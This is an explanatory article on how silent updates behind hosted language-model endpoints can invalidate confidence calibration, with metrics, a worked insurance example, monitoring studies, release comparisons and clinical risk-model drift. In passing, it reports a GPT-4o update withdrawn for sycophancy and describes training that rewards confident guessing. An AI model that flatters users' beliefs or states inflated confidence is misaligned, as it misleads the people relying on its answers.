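# Keeping AI confidence estimates valid when the underlying model is silently updated

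## What makes an AI confidence estimate valid, and how can an update break it?

A confidence estimate is a number between 0 and 1 offered as the probability that an AI system's answer is correct. Organisations use these estimates to decide which answers to act on and which to send to a person for review. For example, they might accept an answer at 0.95 automatically but review one at 0.60. This is sound only if the estimates match how often the answers are correct, so about 95% of answers given 0.95 should be correct.

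Many organisations that work this way rent the model from a provider, the company that operates it and can change it. These organisations, called deployers, send requests to an endpoint, which consists of an address and a model name, and they see only the inputs and outputs. A silent update is any change behind the endpoint that alters the outputs but not the endpoint name, and that the provider does not announce to deployers. After a silent update, the confidence estimates can stop matching how often the answers are right, even though every response still has the same format and includes a plausible confidence number.

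### Where the numbers come from

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the T-th root to compare answers of different lengths. If the answer is a single letter or category, the probability of that one token is enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probability is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction; every other kind must be elicited or interpreted. Not every deployer has access to token probabilities,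 because only some endpoints return their logarithms with the text, usually for the few most likely tokens at each position. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned these logarithms on request.

A deployer can also prompt the model to add a confidence figure from 0 to 100 to its answer. This works on any endpoint that returns text and costs almost nothing extra, but rewording the request can change the figure. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. Editing the confidence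 prompt therefore changes how confidence is measured.

A deployer can estimate confidence without asking the model to report it by sending the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and taking the share of responses that give the most common answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its comparison of methods that this requires one call per sample. A handful of samples gives only a coarse scale. A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In the trivia study, all three extra samples matched the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

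Which signal works best seems to depend on the model and the task. Meyer and colleagues found stated confidence much better than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the same signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement was slightly better at ranking answers by correctness, while stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. On 50 competition mathematics problems, stated confidence was close to useless because only three responses contained a readable figure, and the average was 0.92 on problems the model mostly got wrong. These samples are small, and the differences on the science questions fell within wide margins of error. Other methods exist, but access to the model limits which ones can be used. Of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested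 for medical consultation, only 11 worked from the generated text alone.

A deployer can pass any raw confidence signal through a recalibration map, a function fitted on answers already known to be right or wrong that turns raw confidence into an estimate of how often such answers are right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) lists the usual maps. Platt scaling fits a straight line on the log-odds scale. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by one constant. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. Recalibration is often necessary because the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant tends to damage calibration even as it improves accuracy.

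### Measuring calibration

Write c for the confidence attached to an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reliability curve gives the share of right answers at each level of confidence:

r(c) = Pr(z = 1 | c)

Confidence estimates are calibrated when r(c) = c at every confidence level c, so that the curve lies on the diagonal. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the estimates are overconfident. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its estimates don't help users decide which answers to check.

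What that model lacks is discrimination, the ability of the estimates to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = Pr(c of a random right answer > c of a random wrong answer)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the estimates are ranked, so dividing every estimate by 100 leaves it unchanged. But anyone who acts on a threshold also depends on the level of the estimates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using two million British patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the formula with the higher one overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention,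 compared with 110 for the other formula.

Two coefficients describe the commonest ways for the level to be wrong. They come from regressing outcomes on the stated confidence, both on the log-odds scale:

logit(r(c)) = a + b × logit(c), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means that the estimates are too high throughout. (Clinical papers often fix b at 1 before estimating a, so their intercepts are not always comparable with those estimated jointly with b.) A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% in a group where 75% have the event, and near zero in a group where 25% do. The intercept and slope can miss a bend in the calibration curve, but estimating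 the curve itself takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If a system is wrong 9% of the time, finding 200 errors requires checking about 2,200 answers.

Expected calibration error, the figure that machine-learning papers most often report, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin g by its share of the n answers:

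ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − mean confidence_g|

Expected calibration error is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because it depends on the choice of bins and taking absolute values hides whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also changes with accuracy. In the simplest case, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, every answer gets the same confidence q and the formula reduces to |accuracy − q|. A calibrated model that becomes less accurate but keeps producing the same confidence is therefore no longer calibrated.

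The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c − z)²

Its advantage is that, on average, no estimates can score better than the true probabilities, whereas giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence is enough to push ECE towards zero. Its drawback is that it mixes calibration with discrimination and question difficulty.

All of these describe averages over many answers. Estimates can match observed accuracy at every confidence level and still be too high for one kind of case and too low for another. Van Calster and colleagues use "strong" calibration to mean calibration for every combination of case characteristics, which they regard as utopian.

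### Changed cases and changed models

Calibration depends on both the model and the cases it is applied to, so a change in either can break it. In medicine, the cases usually change while the model stays fixed. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes (for example, a hospital updates its screening and sees different laboratory values), from concept drift, in which the same inputs start to imply a different outcome. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, eventually predicted more than twice the mortality that hospitals observed.

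People who deploy language models face this problem too. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a recalibration map on clean text, then put the same text into capitals without changing the model. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced ECE on the capitalised text to 0.169, while a map fitted on that text reduced it to 0.116.

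In a silent update, the reverse happens. The model changes while the claims, questions or patient notes keep arriving as before. A clinical risk formula predicts something that replacing the formula doesn't affect, such as the course of a patient's tumour. But a language model's confidence is about its own answer, so an update can change the confidence, the correctness of the answer, or both.

Several things can change behind a fixed endpoint name:

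- The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Providers may fine-tune them, train them further by reinforcement learning, prune them, or substitute a smaller model distilled from the original, a range of changes that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) and Chauvin and colleagues both treat as realistic.
- Numerical precision. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory and money.
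- The system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's text. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the X platform got a version with an altered one.
- Routing, which decides the machine or model variant that handles a request. A provider might switch to a lighter model at peak hours, or misdirect traffic by mistake, as Anthropic did in August 2025, when at the worst hour an error affected 16% of requests to one model, InfoQ (2025) reported. The deployer then gets a blend of two reliability curves.
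- Serving software and hardware. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests share a batch. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that batch size, precision and hardware can all alter the generated text. For the same reason log probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests even when nobody has updated anything.

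Of the changes covered here, a change in numerical precision has the best-documented effect on confidence. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits it was already overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.68, an accuracy of 0.49 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.182. At 4 bits the ECE rose to 0.332, because accuracy dropped while confidence in the chosen answer stayed high. Larger models may suffer less. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that the severity varies between model families and that recalibration works. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) kept the error rate among accepted answers below a 10% target at every precision by calibrating at the same precision as the deployed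 model. A deployer can do this only if it knows that the precision has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose that a firm sorts insurance claims with a rented model. It accepts an answer automatically when the calibrated confidence is 0.90 or more, and a clerk reviews the rest. From past claims the firm has learned that the model is overconfident in a regular way: the true log-odds of a right answer are half the raw log-odds. Its recalibration map is therefore

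logit(calibrated) = 0.5 × logit(raw)

An answer with a raw confidence of 0.99 has odds of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 and log-odds of ln 99 = 4.595. Halving the log-odds gives 2.298, which corresponds to odds of 9.95 and a probability of 9.95 / 10.95 = 0.909. The answer clears the threshold, and about 91 of every 1,000 answers like it are wrong.

A silent update then changes the model so that the true log-odds are only a quarter of the raw log-odds. A raw confidence of 0.99 now corresponds to true log-odds of 4.595 / 4 = 1.149, or odds of 3.154 and a probability of 3.154 / 4.154 = 0.759. The firm's map still returns 0.909, so the firm still accepts the answer. Of 1,000 such answers, 241 are now wrong.

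| Raw confidence | Firm's calibrated confidence | Share right before update | Share right after update | Errors per 1,000, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.634 | 250, 366 |
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.676 | 187, 324 |
| 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 100, 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 91, 241 |
| 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.849 | 31, 151 |

On the firm's own scale the change is easy to state. The new truth is 0.25 × logit(raw), and the firm's figure is 0.5 × logit(raw), so

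logit(share right) = 0 + 0.5 × logit(calibrated)

The calibration slope has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the intercept is still 0. For answers with a raw confidence of 0.99, the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 0.15. Their Brier score has risen from 0.083 to 0.205, mostly because it is now harder to predict which of these answers are correct. Replacing the confidence of 0.909 with the correct 0.759 would lower the score only to 0.183.

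Two different updates could produce these figures. In one, the model answers as well as before but its raw log-odds double. Claims that used to get a calibrated 0.75 and go to a clerk now reach 0.90 and pass, so the firm automatically accepts more claims. Discrimination, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, is unchanged. In a simulation in Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, doubling the log-odds of correct risk estimates cut the slope to 0.503 and raised ECE from 0.033 to 0.107, while the AUROC stayed at 0.746. (The correct estimates had a nonzero ECE because binning 1,000 cases adds noise.) In the other update, the raw confidences stay the same but the answers get worse, as in the 4-bit model above. The same number of claims pass, but more of them pass wrongly, and discrimination gets worse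 too.

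## Do providers change models silently, and does calibration move when they do?

Providers do change models without telling deployers, and researchers monitoring endpoints from outside have recorded dozens of likely cases. It is less clear how these silent changes affect calibration. Retraining a model or replacing it with the next version can greatly change how confidence relates to correctness, but nearly all the measurements compare models with different names. Few measurements track confidence under one unchanged endpoint name, and the most direct one was inconclusive.

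### How often endpoints change

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*. It is weak evidence of silent updates because, as Chauvin and colleagues object, the versions were explicitly different. In 2022 the same researchers had tested machine-learning services other than language models and found significant shifts in a third of them. Running benchmarks often enough to tell when a model changed is also expensive. The developer of DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five language models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

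Chauvin and colleagues used a much cheaper test, which sends a single letter and compares the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They queried 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each stretch of 24 hourly responses with the next. Because they had no record of what the providers had done, they used a strict threshold and flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year.

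| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
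| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

If changes arrive independently at the average rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint has a 58% chance of at least one change within a year (1 − e^−0.86 = 0.58). Few deployers face the average rate, though. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host. The company that altered the service was therefore usually a host rather than the model's developer. Choosing an open-weight model doesn't prevent such changes, because a host can change how it compresses, configures or routes the model while the published weights stay the same.

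OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change. At the average rate they would have had about six changes, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with a true rate as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and the test covers only models that return log probabilities. The host also matters for OpenAI's own models. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, but none in OpenAI's dated snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024.

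In June and July 2025, some of the providers were asked about the changes suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change.

The count of 37 could be too high or too low. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so they are probably one event counted twice. One change at Chutes altered only the decoded text and not the probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Such an edit might not affect calibration. The count could also miss gradual changes, because a provider that moves its machines to a new version over several weeks might never produce a day-to-day jump above the threshold.

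*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* covers endpoints that return only text. Its test uses inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the output, because a small change to the model then makes one more likely than the other. The researchers found at least one such input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In an earlier monitoring run, they queried 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change, meaning a shift with at least four stable days on either side. Over 3.3 endpoint-years, that is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 4.7. This rate is nearly three times the one from log probabilities, but the two studies monitored different endpoints with different tests, and eight changes are too few to rank the rates.

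One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, and recorded this in its public changelog. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the redirect silent, "though with a public announcement". A deployer that didn't read the changelog would have kept sending requests to the old name and receiving answers from the new model. Two more of the changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar swaps, since Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 six days before the Mistral redirect.

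These projects show that changes happen and roughly how often, but not how many did harm, because neither checked whether answers were right or compared them with a confidence estimate.

### Incidents that became public

In August and September 2025 Anthropic had several faults in the infrastructure that serves its Claude models. They degraded the responses and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* recounts. The weeks of delay are easier to understand with some arithmetic. Take the insurance firm whose accepted answers were right 90.9% of the time before an update and 75.9% after it, and suppose that only 16% of its requests reach the worse model:

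0.84 × 0.909 + 0.16 × 0.759 = 0.885

Errors among these answers rise from 91 to 115 per 1,000, compared with 241 after a full switch. A partial fault like this is hard to see in a firm's error rate. The average also understates the risk to a customer who gets an affected answer, because that answer is as likely to be wrong as one from the bad model but is still given the good model's confidence figure. Anthropic could not have announced these faults in advance because it did not know about them.

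OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and then withdrew the update. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the withdrawal to users' frustration with the model's overly sycophantic behaviour. A sycophantic model shifts its answers towards whatever the user seems to believe. This matters for calibration because accuracy can fall on requests that contain a mistaken suggestion and hold steady on the rest, so an average over all requests may hide the problem. The withdrawal changed the model a second time, so a deployer that had refitted its recalibration map on the updated model's answers would have needed to refit it again.

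xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the three alterations to Grok's system prompt in 2025 and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The alterations concerned the version of Grok built into X, so they are weak evidence about the endpoints that xAI sells to deployers. But they show that a few lines in the system prompt can change a model's behaviour for everyone at once without retraining.

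An outsider can easily mistake another fault for a silent update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and let that model adjust its style to the verdicts. A coupling score measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated snapshot, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that OpenAI must have changed the snapshot. But the requests had gone through a third-party proxy, and when Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June, the scores were back near 1. A fault at the proxy or in the experiment would explain the exact zeros at least as well as a changed snapshot.

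*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for longer, testing how well they predicted a material's band gap, the energy that separates conducting from non-conducting electron states. Over 18 months, GPT-4o's prediction error varied by 42.8%, with a notable shift after an endpoint update in November 2024. Even fine-tuned models drifted. The paper tracked the size of the errors but not the model's confidence. If confidence stayed the same while the errors grew or shrank, calibration must have changed.

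### What further training does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained the first widely known before-and-after comparison. It plotted calibration curves for the model as first trained on text and again after post-training, the later stage that makes it a helpful assistant. The post-trained model was much less well calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration metrics in any of the later reports on major models that it surveyed, including OpenAI's. The evidence for newer models therefore comes from outside researchers, who mostly experiment on open-weight models that they can retrain themselves.

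Their work concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For mathematics and programming the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and c the confidence it states. Then

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The stated confidence c does not appear in the result. A model that answers with a wild guess and a confidence of 0.99 earns as much as one that makes the same guess and admits to 0.10. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such rewards do not penalise guessing, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind damages calibration. Their remedy adds a scoring rule to the reward. With the Brier score as the rule, and z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the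 reward is z − (c − z)², and its expected value works out as

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term rises with p, so being right more often still increases the reward. Damani and colleagues proved that a reward built this way favours models that are both accurate and calibrated, and that this holds for any bounded scoring rule of the same type.

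In practice, training for accuracy and training for calibration can interfere with each other. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also found that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They argue that the adjustments that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and propose a method that separates the two objectives. In their tests, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, got a less favourable result when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Accuracy across five test sets was 63.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 58.8% with the method of Ma and colleagues and 53.9% with that of Damani and colleagues. If that loss of accuracy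 is typical, a provider that competes on accuracy has a reason to leave calibration out of its training.

Ni and colleagues also measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affected the confidence that the model states in words, and their results complicate the idea that such training worsens calibration. The figures are averages over five mathematics sets and five sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Stage | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Expected calibration error |
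|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before | 47.3% | 0.983 | 0.508 |
| Mathematics | After | 60.2% | 0.974 | 0.339 |
| Factual | Before | 31.2% | 0.931 | 0.638 |
| Factual | After | 31.1% | 0.908 | 0.612 |

The model's stated confidence was already near 1 before the training, so it had almost no room to rise. Calibration error fell only because the model became better at mathematics. That helps someone who reads the raw figures, but it hurts a deployer who uses a recalibration map. A map fitted before the training would have converted a stated 0.98 to about 0.47 on these problems. After the training, such answers were right about 60% of the time, so the old map would have been 13 percentage points too low and the deployer would have sent good answers to review unnecessarily. The same map would have stayed roughly right on the factual questions, where accuracy did not move, so one update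 can break calibration for one kind of request and leave it intact for another.

A broader comparison found the same pattern as the GPT-4 curves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open-weight models on eight classification tasks. Some models had only their initial training on text, while others had also been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Mean expected calibration error for stated confidence was 0.191 without instruction tuning and 0.287 with it. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the untuned models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models got their formatting rules in a system prompt. The models that deployers rent through an endpoint have normally been instruction-tuned already, so a silent update is unlikely to introduce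 this change and more likely to replace one tuned version with another.

### One named release compared with the next

Several studies test whether calibration carries over from one release to the next in the same model family. This is indirect evidence about silent updates, because each release has a new name, and a developer may save its larger revisions for a new name. But the comparisons do indicate what happens when a provider quietly redirects a deployer's requests to a newer release.

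ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The successive releases compare as follows.

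| Releases | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 67.3% → 74.5% | 0.124 → 0.141 | 0.191 → 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 74.5% → 76.0% | 0.141 → 0.069 | 0.149 → 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 57.8% → 70.8% | 0.169 → 0.110 | 0.251 → 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 0.110 → 0.096 | 0.183 → 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% → 82.7% | 0.198 → 0.086 | 0.213 → 0.103 |

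Changes in accuracy are a poor guide to changes in calibration. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while the calibration error halved. From Opus 4.1 to 4.5, accuracy rose by 7 points and the calibration error went up slightly, though by little more than the variation between runs. A deployer that checked only accuracy when moving from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have missed a large shift in what the confidence figures mean.

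Most of these shifts were improvements, but even an improvement can invalidate a recalibration map. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. A map fitted on an overconfident predecessor lowers every confidence estimate, so it would lower Opus 4.6's estimates when they were already too low.

Switching to a lighter model can harm calibration much more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a calibration error of 0.344, four times that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a worse Brier score than guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. If a provider sent overflow traffic from the large model to the small one at busy hours, the confidence figures for that traffic would be close to useless. Changing reasoning effort mattered far less in the one case that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested. GPT-5 had calibration errors of 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 at low, standard and high effort, differences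 well within the variation between runs.

Among open-weight models, the differences between versions were smaller. Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of successive versions and found a statistically significant change in calibration error in only one, a drop from 0.258 to 0.204 between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The error was somewhat higher for Llama 3.1 (0.234) than for Llama 3 (0.197), but the difference fell just short of significance. It rose only slightly between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from 0.144 to 0.151.

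The Qwen pair shows why a stable calibration error can mislead. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much confidence, stated on a scale of 0 to 10, varied across questions. For the 14-billion-parameter versions without instruction tuning, the standard deviation fell from 1.23 in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3. Across the Qwen models, the correlation between stated confidence and the model's own token probabilities fell from 0.34 to 0.22. When scores bunch together like this, a threshold that used to send a tenth of answers to review may send almost none, or half of them, even if the average gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

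The firm Variance ran into the same problem in practice. *Alignment is not free* (mlin4589, 2025) describes how it lost a usable confidence signal when it changed models. The author suspected post-training, based on the GPT-4 curves, but called this "more of a hunch" and wondered whether anyone could reproduce the effect. This is one company's experience with a model change it made itself, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. The loss it describes is worse than a shift in level, because a new recalibration map can correct confidence figures that are merely too high or too low. If the figures no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, the deployer must find another signal.

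### The same endpoint name in two periods

Deployers most need to know whether confidence estimates from a model with an unchanged name, measured in the same way, still mean the same thing a few months later. The monitoring projects followed unchanged names without measuring calibration, and the comparisons of releases that did measure it were not made under an unchanged name. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) came closest to tracking calibration under an unchanged name.

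Joshi's test is a chess variant in which either player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. At each turn the model names the opposing pieces most likely to hold that status and gives a probability for each. The game software records where the royal status really is, so every probability can be scored at once. The score is the model's Brier score minus the score it would have got by spreading its probability evenly over all the opponent's remaining pieces:

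score = mean (p − y)² − mean (1/N − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave to a piece, y is 1 if that piece was the royal one and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of remaining pieces. A positive score means the model would have done better by giving every remaining piece the same probability. These probabilities are about the state of a game rather than the correctness of an answer, but they raise the same question of whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted.

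Joshi had earlier found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was correct about only one of the 62 captures it was highly confident about. In a later period, Joshi ran new games under the same model name with the original test set-up. The model again did worse than an even spread, scoring 0.053 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.071), which matches the earlier finding in direction. Joshi then rebuilt the test, changing six parts at once. On a single day, the model scored 0.043 lower on the rebuilt test than on the original.

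The estimate for any further effect of the serving period was −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.016. The interval includes zero, so the data are not good evidence that Google changed the model in a way that mattered. But it also includes a change almost as large as the model's whole deficit, so the data don't show that the model stayed the same. Joshi declines to call the result evidence of drift. It comes from one game, one fixed opponent and one model name, and determining whether the model drifted would take many more games.

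Changing the test set-up made a clearer difference, moving the score by two and a half times the estimated effect of the serving period. A deployer that revises its prompt, output limit or connection software in the same month as a suspected update will struggle to tell which change moved the confidence estimates. Comparing differently named models gave a more decisive result. Under the rebuilt test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still did worse than an even spread, at about 0.025, while Gemini 3.7 did better, at about −0.012. The two models differ in size class as well as release, so the gap can't be attributed to the newer version alone.

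### A calibrator that kept working

Some ways of estimating confidence may survive an update better than others. Ni and colleagues, who also measured stated confidence, built a separate calibrator called CoCal. This small neural network uses the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token, to predict whether the finished answer is right. It learns from answers that the model produces during reinforcement learning, which are already marked right or wrong for that training. Adding the calibrator doesn't change how the language model learns.

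Ni and colleagues also applied a fitted calibrator to a changed model, which the comparisons of releases did not do. They trained calibrators on the record up to each of three stages of the model's training and tested each one on the model from the other two stages. In the six mismatched pairs, expected calibration error ranged from 0.092 to 0.119 and AUROC from 0.869 to 0.893. The calibrator matched to the final model scored 0.096 and 0.896, so the mismatch did very little harm. Judging by the stated confidence on mathematics, a map fitted at the start of the same training would have been off by 13 percentage points by the end.

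The result is encouraging, but half of the pairs were easier than a real update. In those pairs, a calibrator trained on the record up to a late stage, which included answers from earlier stages, was tested on an earlier model. Only the other three pairs, which tested an early calibrator on a later model, resemble what a deployer would face. All the models also came from a single training run on mathematics problems. When Ni and colleagues applied the calibrators to models trained by the two rival methods, confidence estimates improved at every stage for one method, but reliably only at the earliest stage for the other. They suspect that the second method, which makes the model reason about its confidence after answering, changes the hidden states too much.

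Most deployers could not use CoCal anyway, because it needs the model's hidden states, and a rented endpoint returns only text and at best some log probabilities. The provider could run such a calibrator itself, return its confidence estimate with each answer, and keep training it through every update. But continued training would not be enough when a host swaps one model for another, because the hidden states of two separately trained networks have no common meaning. When Together AI replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one, a calibrator for the old model would not have worked with the new one.

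## What has medicine learned from risk models that lost calibration?

Doctors have long used clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's risk from recorded characteristics. Researchers have followed some of these models for about ten years, much longer than anyone has tracked the calibration of a rented AI model. In the best-known cases, the models increasingly overestimated risk but still ranked patients about as well as before.

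### Heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die soon after heart surgery. Its developers published it in 1999, using data on 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. All of those patients had surgery by the end of 1995. Surgeons used the score to judge individual risk, and hospitals used it to benchmark the quality of their surgery.

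The largest test of how EuroSCORE aged covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predictions rose because the patients were older and had more risk factors, perhaps because better anaesthesia and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. EuroSCORE included the extra risk factors but still gave them their 1995 weights.

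Its AUROC, the measure of how well it ranked patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A rough calculation shows how that is possible. On the log-odds scale, the gap between prediction and outcome at the end of the period was

logit(0.028) − logit(0.076) = −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

If the same gap applied to every patient, someone with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 8%, and someone with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 1.8%. Every estimate was far too high, but the patients were still ranked correctly by risk.

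The error also made the benchmark too lenient. At the end of the period, a hospital with typical patients and twice the average death rate would have had a mortality of 5.6%. The model predicted 7.6%, so the hospital would have looked better than expected.

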